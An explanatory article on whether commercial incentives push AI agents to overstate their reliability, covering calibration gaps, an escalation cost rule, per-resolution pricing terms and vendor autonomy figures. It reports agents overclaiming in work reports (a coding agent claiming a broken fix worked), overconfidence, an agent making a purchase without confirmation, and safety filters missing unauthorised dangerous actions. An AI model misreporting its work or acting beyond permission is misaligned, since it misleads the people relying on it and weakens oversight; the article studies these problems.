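# Commercial incentives for AI agents to overstate their own reliability

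## What does it mean for an AI agent to overstate its reliability?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with several steps, such as editing a program and running the tests, or looking up a customer's order and issuing a refund. The person who assigns the task usually doesn't watch each step, so much of what they know about the result comes from how sure the agent sounded, whether it stopped to ask anything, and what it reported at the end. Any of these can make the agent look more reliable than it is. The company selling the agent has a financial interest in how reliable it looks, which raises the question of whether commercial pressure makes agents overstate their reliability.

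Definitions of an agent differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broad goal, change something in the world beyond the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. The index leaves out products made for a single domain, but a system that only handles refunds is still an agent in the ordinary sense.

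The vendor is the company that sells the agent, and it often didn't train the model inside. Most products in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, support only OpenAI's models. If a Breeze agent sounds too sure of itself, the cause could be OpenAI's training or the software and instructions HubSpot put around the model. A customer's settings might also contribute.

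A high success rate alone doesn't make an agent reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering, where people also assess whether a system behaves consistently, how it handles faults, how severe its failures are, and whether anyone can predict them. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. A person reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect. Overstatement matters most for predicting failures, because it hides which tasks needed review.

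### Four sources of overstatement

An agent's stated confidence is the probability of success that it gives or that its wording conveys. "This fixes the login bug," for example, conveys something close to certainty. A single estimate of 80% is hard to fault, because a task with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five, but an agent's estimates can be checked over many tasks. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed.

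Weather forecasts provide an example of poor calibration. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of the US channel's forecasts with actual rainfall at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2% and it rained in 18.0% of cases, so the channel overstated the chance of rain by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

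For agents too, the signed calibration gap is average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks, then had a second agent running the same model review each fix and estimate the chance it was correct. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the estimates averaged 77% but the fixes worked 22% of the time, a gap of +55 percentage points. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on other kinds of task and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated.

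An agent can also overstate its reliability without expressing any confidence, by carrying on when it should escalate. To escalate is to stop and pass a decision or task to a person, which includes asking a question. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Vendors directly control part of this behaviour. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds on its own once a task has begun.

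An agent can also overstate its reliability in its final report by overclaiming, which means reporting work or success that its own record contradicts or does not support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its work only after a challenge, and found that the new code discarded every database instruction because each one started with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it had no grounds for reporting that the change worked, and a developer who relied on the report would have thought the job was done.

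Overclaiming is easier to identify than overconfidence, since one transcript can be enough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by asking agents to review a set of files and checking which files each agent opened. If an agent reports a complete review and the log shows an unopened file, it has overclaimed, regardless of how good the review was or why it made the false statement. The test also separates overclaiming from hallucination, the usual word for a model's false statements, because it compares the agent's report with a log of its actions, while a check for hallucination compares a model's statements with its source material or with facts about the world. An agent that skips files and leaves this out of its report makes no false claim, but Smyth and colleagues still count the result as misleading.

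The vendor's advertising is separate from the agent's own reports because people write it. Either can overstate the agent's reliability while the other is accurate. Of the 30 products in the index, 11 advertise the automation of business work such as sales, support or IT. Only nine of the 30 have published scores on capability tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about safety testing by outsiders for 23 of them. An advertisement can be true without published test results, but buyers then have little to check it against. The evidence that the law requires an advertiser to hold before making a factual claim about a product is called substantiation.

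### When an agent should ask

To say that an agent acted when it should have escalated, one needs a standard for when it should. The usual one compares two costs. Suppose a human check costs c_l, mostly in the person's time, and an error that nobody catches costs c_w. Let p be the agent's chance of being right. Escalating costs c_l. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation is the cheaper choice when c_l is smaller than (1 − p) × c_w, and rearranging that gives the rule:

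**escalate when p < 1 − c_l / c_w**

Suppose a check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $20. Skipping the check saves money on average only if the agent is more than 75% likely to be right (1 − 5/20). An agent that is right 60% of the time on some kind of task, but estimates its chances at 80%, expects errors to cost $4 per task (20% of $20). That is less than the $5 check, so it acts without one. The true expected cost is $8 (40% of $20), so the buyer loses an average of $3 per task compared with paying for the check.

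Underconfidence also costs money. An agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates its chances at 70% will escalate at a cost of $5 when acting would have cost $2 on average, so it also loses $3 each time.

An agent might face 100 tasks, 50 that it gets right 60% of the time and 50 that it gets right 90% of the time. If it never escalates, its errors cost the buyer $500. If it escalates everything, the checks also cost $500. If it follows the rule, it passes the 50 harder tasks to a person and handles the rest, and the total falls to $350. A vendor would therefore miss the best result if it aimed for the fewest escalations or treated every extra question as a gain in safety.

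DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost for a well-calibrated agent. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the cost in either direction, and raises it more as the bias grows. The mechanism is simple. An agent that overrates its chances by 20 points and applies the 75% threshold is really applying one of 55%, so it acts on everything between 55% and 75% that a person should have seen. (How well current models follow the rule is an empirical question of its own.)

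The rule makes the generous assumptions that both costs are known and that p is trustworthy. The cost of a check is the easier one to work out. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the reviewer's time by the hourly rate, so ten minutes at $30 an hour would give the $5 above. The cost of an uncaught error is often a guess. As for p, computer scientists have known a version of the rule since 1970 as Chow's rule, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, includes a warning that it is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates and therefore inexact, as an agent's scores always are.

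The simple rule also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a junior agent that can pass work to a senior one. When only the final decision remains, the threshold becomes the reviewer's own reliability minus c_l / c_w. The 75% threshold in the example drops to 65% with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, and to 60% with one who is right 85% of the time. At 60%, the agent that looked reckless under the simple rule breaks even. A low number of escalations is therefore weak evidence of overstatement on its own, because an agent that asks less than the simple rule recommends may just have tired or careless reviewers.

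Both costs in the rule fall on whoever delegated the task. The rule does not include the vendor's income, so the threshold that is best for the buyer may not be the one that earns the vendor the most.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

A vendor that gains when its agent looks dependable has more reason to fix underconfidence than overconfidence, so over time the agent's remaining misjudgements should tend toward overconfidence. If they were random, the agent would overrate its chances on some tasks and underrate them on others.

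In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' estimates leaned toward overconfidence. On tasks the agents failed, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more. On tasks they completed successfully, only 11% put it below 30%. Hard tasks almost automatically make the average estimate higher than the success rate. If the success rate is 22%, an agent that picks numbers at random between 0 and 100 will average 50%, a gap of +28 points, without leaning toward overconfidence. But random picks would also put about 30% of the estimates in each of those two groups, far from the observed 62% and 11%. The lean therefore looks real, at least for those three models on those tasks.

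The pattern is weaker elsewhere. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' confidence in their own accuracy, using tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were underconfident more often than not. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5-mini, so even if commercial pressure does make models more overconfident, the effect isn't large enough to be visible in all of them.

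Financial auditors have long treated estimates that all lean in the same direction as a warning sign. *AS 2810*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, covers this in paragraph 27. If every estimate in a company's accounts is reasonable on its own, but all of them differ from the best-supported figure in the direction that raises earnings, the auditor should evaluate whether this indicates management bias, though the pattern alone does not prove it.

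The weather forecasts show why auditors are right to stop there, since a bias need not come from a commercial motive. The Weather Channel is a business, and its same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but Bickel and Kim point to the way the forecasts were produced. Forecasters at the channel changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and a computer program then adjusted the rain probability to fit. The program seemed to treat all probabilities below about 30% as much the same. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) made a much larger comparison of forecasts from one day ahead onwards and found that the channel's average error was close to zero, with the sign changing from one lead time to another. The National Weather Service, a public agency, had a more consistent bias, understating the chance of rain by 3 to 5 percentage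 points on average. Part of that may be because the agency generally left low probabilities off its web page and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about commercial incentives tend to conflate three claims, one of which is that agents overstate their reliability. Researchers can test this claim without knowing anything about a vendor's finances, by comparing what agents state, do and report with what happened.

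Evidence that vendors profit from overstatement has to come from contracts, prices and buyers' behaviour, because a transcript cannot show whether the vendor made money. Under resolution-based pricing, for example, the buyer pays for each case counted as resolved, so the vendor may earn a fee when its agent wrongly closes a case. The vendor may also lose the renewal once the buyer notices.

The claim that profit causes the overstatement is the hardest to support, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A model could pick up a confident manner in training without anyone intending it, and the vendor could simply benefit. A company could also tune its agent to sound surer in the hope of sales that never arrive, in which case the incentive led to the overstatement but there was no profit. Showing cause would require evidence that the overstatement changes when the incentive changes. One could,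 for example, compare two vendors that sell agents built on the same model to similar customers, where one is paid per resolved case and the other by the month. Internal records would also help if they showed a company choosing between a better-calibrated version and a more confident one, and its reasons.

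## What do vendors measure and charge for, and what does that reward?

When an agent overstates its reliability, its vendor can profit through the fees it charges or the figures it advertises. The effect of fees is clearest in customer service, where some vendors charge for each case the agent resolves. Vendors usually sell coding agents by subscription or usage, so no fee depends on a single task, but they publish figures on how long these agents work alone and how rarely people interrupt them.

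Most AI vendors still don't charge by result. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 23% of the AI builders in a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

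### When a case counts as resolved

Fin is a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, which Salesforce now owns (Salesforce, 2026). It costs $0.99 per resolution. A case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or receives an answer and then writes nothing for 24 hours. The vendor calls the second kind an assumed resolution and charges the same price for it. It therefore earns as much from a customer who gives up and leaves as from one who confirms that the answer helped, unless the agent detects frustration and escalates first, which is free. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the vendor cancels the charge.

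According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the buyer pays for a conversation that Fin has answered and not escalated, even if one of the buyer's employees closes it. A buyer can also set Fin to collect details before it passes a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying without supplying those details, that counts as a resolution.

A vendor earns less when its agent asks a clarifying question than when it guesses. Fin's vendor charges $0.99 if the customer never replies to an answer, but nothing if the customer never replies to a question. Suppose one in five customers leaves after the agent's first message, whatever it contains. Over 1,000 conversations, the vendor would collect $198 less if the agent opened with a question instead of a guess.

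Fin also charges for some handoffs to a person. *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, by the rival vendor My AskAI, dates this change to late 2025. A buyer can write a Procedure, a set of steps for one kind of case, that ends by passing the customer to a person, and Fin charges $0.99 for completing it. This weakens the incentive to avoid escalation, but only for handoffs the buyer has written into a Procedure. Fin still earns nothing if the customer asks for a person or the case meets one of the buyer's general escalation rules. An instruction to pass large refunds to a person therefore costs the buyer $0.99 each time if it is in a Procedure, and nothing if it is in the general rules.

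Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, waits longer, until 72 hours have passed without a follow-up. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request. Zendesk charges for cases that pass, which it calls verified resolutions. It doesn't charge for cases that fail, which it calls contained resolutions, or for escalated cases. These terms date from May 2026, and Zendesk is moving existing accounts to them with 30 days' notice, so some buyers may still be on older terms.

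The check is better than relying on silence alone, because it can catch an answer that plainly missed the point. But the model reads only the text of the conversation, so it may accept one in which the agent says a refund is on its way when none was issued. Zendesk also runs the check itself, so it decides when it can charge the fee.

Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent costs $2 per resolution. Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* describes a narrower exemption, citing Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at Salesforce. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback isn't explicitly negative, and either the session ended without escalation or the last feedback was explicitly positive. If the customer gives no feedback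 and doesn't ask for a person, the case counts as resolved when the session times out, after two hours for messages or ten minutes for voice.

Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce has no way of seeing why a customer left. So Salesforce can charge the buyer $2 for a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so. If the buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce offers transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly, but if the customer simply stopped replying, the transcript can't show whether the agent solved the problem.

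Sierra, another seller of customer-service agents, has no single public definition of a paid outcome. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra agrees the criteria with each buyer beforehand, and the outcome can be a resolved conversation, a sale, or a customer who decided not to cancel. Escalation is free "in most cases". Its competitor Decagon lets buyers choose between a fixed price for every conversation and a higher price for each resolved one, with free escalation. Jiang (2024) reports in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* that most of Decagon's customers preferred to pay per conversation.

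| Vendor | Fee per resolution | What happens when the customer goes silent | Fee when a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Counts as resolved after 24 hours | None, except $0.99 for a handoff planned in a Procedure |
| Zendesk | Depends on the contract | Counts after 72 hours if a language model approves | None |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Counts after 2 hours (messages) or 10 minutes (voice) | None, unless the last feedback is explicitly positive |
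| Sierra | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None "in most cases" |
| Decagon, per-resolution plan | Depends on the contract | No public time limit in its pricing post | None |

Descriptions of these rules tend to make them sound stricter than they are. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that buyers pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But Fin also charges for assumed resolutions, in which the customer is silent for 24 hours after an answer. Fin's own *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* is more candid. It mentions the objection that some vendors count a customer's silence after a timeout as success, calls it "a legitimate concern", and advises buyers to ask every vendor what triggers a charge.

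### What the fee rewards

In the earlier example, a human check cost the buyer $5 and a wrong answer cost $20, so the agent should have escalated whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. The vendor's sum is different. Suppose the vendor charges $0.99 per resolution, the agent has a 60% chance of being right, and customers notice half of its wrong answers and come back for help. The vendor collects the fee when the answer is right (60% of cases) and when it is wrong but nobody notices (20%):

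**expected fee from acting = $0.99 × (0.60 + 0.20) = $0.79**

The vendor earns nothing when the agent escalates a case to a person, so it benefits when the agent answers, even if the buyer would be better off with a person handling the case.

On these terms the vendor never has a reason to escalate a case, however likely the agent is to be wrong. Even an agent that was always wrong would earn the vendor about $0.50 per case, because half of its errors go unnoticed. The fee rewards accuracy only weakly. Raising the agent's chance of being right from 60% to 90% adds about $0.15 per case, which is less than the roughly $0.20 the vendor would gain by leaving it at 60% and making every wrong answer go unnoticed.

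This leaves out the vendor's running costs, which can change the result. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each Fin resolution to cost it $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99. While resolutions cost more than the fee, Intercom had no short-term reason to want more of them, though it may have wanted more in order to win customers. Its chief executive says the margins later became healthy. An escalated conversation also uses computing power, so the relevant cost is how much more the vendor spends to answer than to escalate.

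Fin's charge for planned handoffs also changes the comparison. When the buyer's Procedure requires a person, handing over earns the vendor a guaranteed $0.99, while answering would earn $0.79 on average, so the vendor gains by following the instruction. It would also gain from some handoffs the buyer didn't need, if it could persuade buyers to put more of them into Procedures.

A penalty could bring the vendor's interest into line with the buyer's. Suppose the vendor pays the buyer an amount L each time someone detects a wrong answer. Let p be the chance that the agent is right and u the share of wrong answers that go unnoticed. The vendor's expected income from acting is then:

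**$0.99 × [p + (1 − p) × u] − L × (1 − p) × (1 − u)**

For the vendor to be indifferent at the buyer's threshold of 75%, this has to equal zero when p is 0.75. With half of the errors unnoticed, the expected fee at that point is $0.87 and the chance of a detected failure is 12.5%, so L comes to about $6.93. Below 75% the vendor now loses money by acting. At 60% it loses $0.59 per case, and at 90% it earns $0.59. (The sum treats $20 as the average cost of a wrong answer, noticed or not, and ignores the fee on the buyer's side because it only moves money between the two companies.)

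The penalty also gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent's calibration. The agent in the earlier example put its chances at 80% when they were really 60%. On a case that a person should have handled, that misjudgement earns the vendor $0.79 without the penalty and costs it $0.59 with the penalty.

The less often anyone notices errors, the larger the penalty has to be. If customers notice only one wrong answer in ten, the required penalty rises from $6.93 to $38.61. A buyer who checks a sample of resolved cases would detect more failures, so a smaller penalty could be enough. None of the five vendors' pricing pages mentions such a penalty. Under the public terms, a vendor loses at most its fee, although a large buyer may negotiate something stricter.

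Vendors that charge by result argue that their interests match the buyer's. Sierra points out that it gets paid only when its agent completes a task, and that vendors who charge per employee account lose revenue if their agents reduce the number of employees. The argument is fair for failures that customers complain about, because the vendor isn't paid for those under resolution-based pricing but would have been under most older pricing. It doesn't cover failures that customers never report.

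Decagon's staff have described the problem themselves. Decagon's *Resolution-based pricing* lists "vendors predisposed to push issues toward 'resolved'" as a risk and suggests customer satisfaction scores as a counterweight. Jiang warns that an upset user may leave and be counted as a resolution, and recommends charging per conversation instead. The vendor then earns the same whether its agent answers or escalates, so the fee no longer rewards either guessing or solving the problem. An agent that escalated everything would earn just as much until the buyer cancelled. Decagon sells both plans and has an interest in promoting per-conversation pricing, which most of its customers already use, but the reasoning holds regardless.

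The fee creates a financial incentive, but a vendor may not act on it. Fin escalates by default when a customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, even though its vendor earns nothing when it does. Buyers can also add their own escalation rules.

### What a resolution rate rewards

Buyers compare agents partly by resolution rate, so a vendor has reason to want a high rate even on cases it doesn't charge for. Salesforce advertises that Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Fin's average rate is 76%, according to Salesforce, and Zendesk told buyers in November 2026 that they could automate up to 84% of service requests. Buyers can't use these figures to rank the products, because one comes from a single website, another is an average over many companies, and "up to" describes the best case. The vendors also differ in how they count conversations where the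 customer stops replying.

Changing how resolutions are counted can raise an AI agent's reported resolution rate without any change in its performance. Before 18 May 2026, Zendesk calculated its automated resolution rate from verified cases alone. It now also counts contained cases, which include those that failed the language model's check. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) tells customers that they may see an increase as a result. For example, if an agent handles 1,000 conversations, of which 400 end as verified resolutions and 100 as contained ones, its rate is 40% under the old formula and 50% under the new one.

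Zendesk had reasonable grounds for the change. The old categories confused customers about what they were paying for, and the dashboard now shows contained and verified cases separately. The company is also recalculating up to two years of past conversations so that buyers' charts won't show a false jump in May. It doesn't charge for contained cases, and in the same announcement it stopped charging for a type of automatic reply. Under rules Zendesk introduced in 2024, that reply had counted as a resolution if nobody wrote back within 72 hours. Zendesk now charges for fewer kinds of conversation but counts more kinds in its headline rate, so a buyer who looks only at that rate will think better of the agent than the billed resolutions justify.

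There is little public evidence on how many silent customers had their problem solved. In the forum thread under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), one customer wrote that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the client had simply left the conversation. This is one anonymous buyer's count, from before the new charges took effect. It also doesn't show whether those clients were satisfied, because customers can leave silently with or without a solution, and those who get what they need often do. If most silent customers are satisfied, counting them as resolved is roughly right, and requiring explicit confirmation would underpay the vendor.

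### How long agents work alone

For coding agents, the comparable figures are autonomy rates, which measure how much an agent does without a person approving its work, asking a question or interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, using data from late 2025 and early 2026 on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on the agents that customers build on its models.

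Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell back somewhat. Anthropic's headline finding that Claude Code is working autonomously for longer therefore applies to only a very small share of its use.

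Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is performing worse.

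Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are closer than the others to what a buyer needs because they pair interventions with results, and they fit the simple explanation that the agent improved and needed less help. But Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded, and the success figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session. The post also omits the underlying success rates, which matter because an agent that went from 10% to 20% would still need constant supervision, while one that went from 40% to 80% might not.

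The study also counted how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 11% it was asking for approval before an action. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. A vendor interested only in long uninterrupted runs would not do this. The company adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, so the count doesn't measure how good its judgement is.

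By contrast, when customers' agents worked through Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications too, and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and the people who assign complex tasks may be more experienced. Still, people supervise agents least on the tasks where agents seem most likely to fail.

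Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that task difficulty and running time aren't directly comparable, but the success rate is a larger problem. It is well below the 75% threshold in the earlier example, so a buyer with those costs shouldn't let the agent finish such a task unchecked. The conclusion may still be right for easier tasks, but Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers give it longer ones.

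None of these figures can show whether an agent stops to ask a person at the right times. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and each asks about 100. One asks about all 50 harmful actions, while the other chooses at random, so it asks about roughly five and carries out the other 45. Both act without asking 90% of the time, so to tell them apart, someone has to check how many of the unreviewed actions were harmful.

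Outsiders can rarely measure agents' autonomy themselves. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, pointed out that Anthropic has measures of autonomy that nobody else has, because it holds the usage data for Claude Code. Customers can collect some data of their own. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with productivity measures from GitHub. But productivity measures don't show how often agents make errors, and most public figures on autonomy still come from the companies that sell the agents.

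With self-driving cars, people had already mistaken an interruption count for a quality score. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing these cars on public roads to report each year how many miles they had driven and how many disengagements they had, meaning times when the test driver took over or the system switched off. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. A company could improve its ranking by building a better car, by driving on easier roads, or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

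### When fewer interruptions are better

Many interruptions are a waste of time, and some make the agent less safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Those prompts changed nothing, though users may have been right to accept them. According to Anthropic, people who see this many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Some then turn the prompts off and have no protection. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

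Asking a developer to approve fewer actions can prevent more errors. Suppose an agent is about to take 100 actions, five of them harmful. If it asks about all 100, a tired developer might catch two of the harmful ones and let three through. Now suppose a filter sends the developer only ten actions, including four of the harmful ones, and the developer has the patience to read all ten carefully and stops those four. Only one harmful action goes ahead, and the developer gets 90% fewer interruptions.

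For the same reason, Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since these rules would make its product less convenient, but approval fatigue is still a good argument against them. A vendor that removes needless prompts improves its product, so any sales it gains that way don't come from overstating reliability.

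Whether fewer prompts are an improvement depends on how well the filter chooses, and vendors differ in how much they publish about that. Both companies now use a second model to decide which actions may go ahead. At Cursor, this model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking anyone, so only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of chats, which can each contain many actions, while the 40% is a share of actions. If blocks fell at random on 4% of reviewed actions, about a third of chats with ten such actions would contain at least one block.

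Anthropic also published its filter's error rates. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. Anthropic describes the filter as a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and arguably a step backwards for people who had been reading each one carefully. Cursor tested its own filter on 6,122 labelled examples from its employees' sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it let through. Without that number, a buyer can see that Cursor's agent interrupts people less often but can't tell whether it has become safer to leave alone.

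## Do buyers prefer an agent that sounds sure?

Fees and advertised figures give a vendor some reason to want an agent that rarely expresses doubt. If buyers also prefer such an agent, the vendor has another reason, one that doesn't depend on the contract. Researcher Wei Xing argued in September 2025 that buyers do have this preference, in an article that Live Science republished from The Conversation. Xing was replying to a paper in which OpenAI researchers proposed that a model should answer only when it is confident enough. Xing predicted that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries, users would quickly abandon it.

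Xing's own evidence is an anecdote that people engage less with the air-quality displays when the system flags uncertain measurements than when it shows confident readings, even if those readings later prove wrong. Xing gives no figures, so the argument is best treated as a prediction.

Researchers have mostly measured how much people like an answer or rely on it. None of the studies discussed below observed anyone buying or cancelling a real AI product, so any effect on a vendor's income has to be inferred. The inference is uncertain because people can dislike hearing "I don't know" and still trust the system's other answers, and they can rely on a product less without cancelling it.

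### Whether people like hearing doubt

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested part of the prediction on 599 people in the United States. Each person saw an AI system respond to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the system refused none of the questions, two (11%) or four (22%), and some groups also saw a short reason for each refusal. Half of the answers it gave were correct, and half were hallucinations the researchers had prepared.

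Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, while the reported averages imply about 3.0 for hallucinations and 3.8 for correct answers. Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers, so they were not entirely fooled. They also thought the AI was more confident when it hallucinated than when it refused. For single responses, these results support Xing's view that users would rather have a doubtful answer than none.

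Participants also rated the system as a whole on 12 qualities, including competence, reliability and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. The combined score didn't differ significantly between the groups. But as Xing would expect, people with a strong need for definite answers, as measured by a questionnaire, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

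Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals were rare. When refusals were frequent, the increase was small and not statistically significant.

The highest refusal rate was below Xing's 30%, and participants had no rival product to switch to. If the same scores held at 30%, unexplained refusals would lower the average rating of a response from about 3.4 to 2.7. A vendor that tracks ratings of single responses would see that drop, while one that surveys customers about the whole product might see nothing wrong. Whether a company thinks honesty is bad for business could therefore depend on which measure it uses.

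Participants also rated the cautious system's remaining answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically read caution as discernment, but the refusals in this experiment showed no discernment, since half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A well-calibrated agent would mostly refuse questions it would have answered wrongly, so its remaining answers would be more accurate. The experiment can't show whether people would notice and reward that.

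An agent can also express doubt while answering. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half of the time. Half of the answers began with a hedge for some participants, who saw either a first-person one such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". All participants could look things up elsewhere.

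| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, both to a statistically significant degree. They didn't significantly change how trustworthy people thought the system was. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce the desire to use it, but their effect on accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. A vendor that chose its wording by asking users which version they wanted to keep using would drop first-person hedges, even though those improved accuracy the most.

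The benefit of hedging depends on how often the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, 34% used their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23% for the rest. Checking helps when half of the answers are wrong, but if the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

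Users seem to like an assistant that asks questions, which is another way of showing it isn't sure. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant didn't change.

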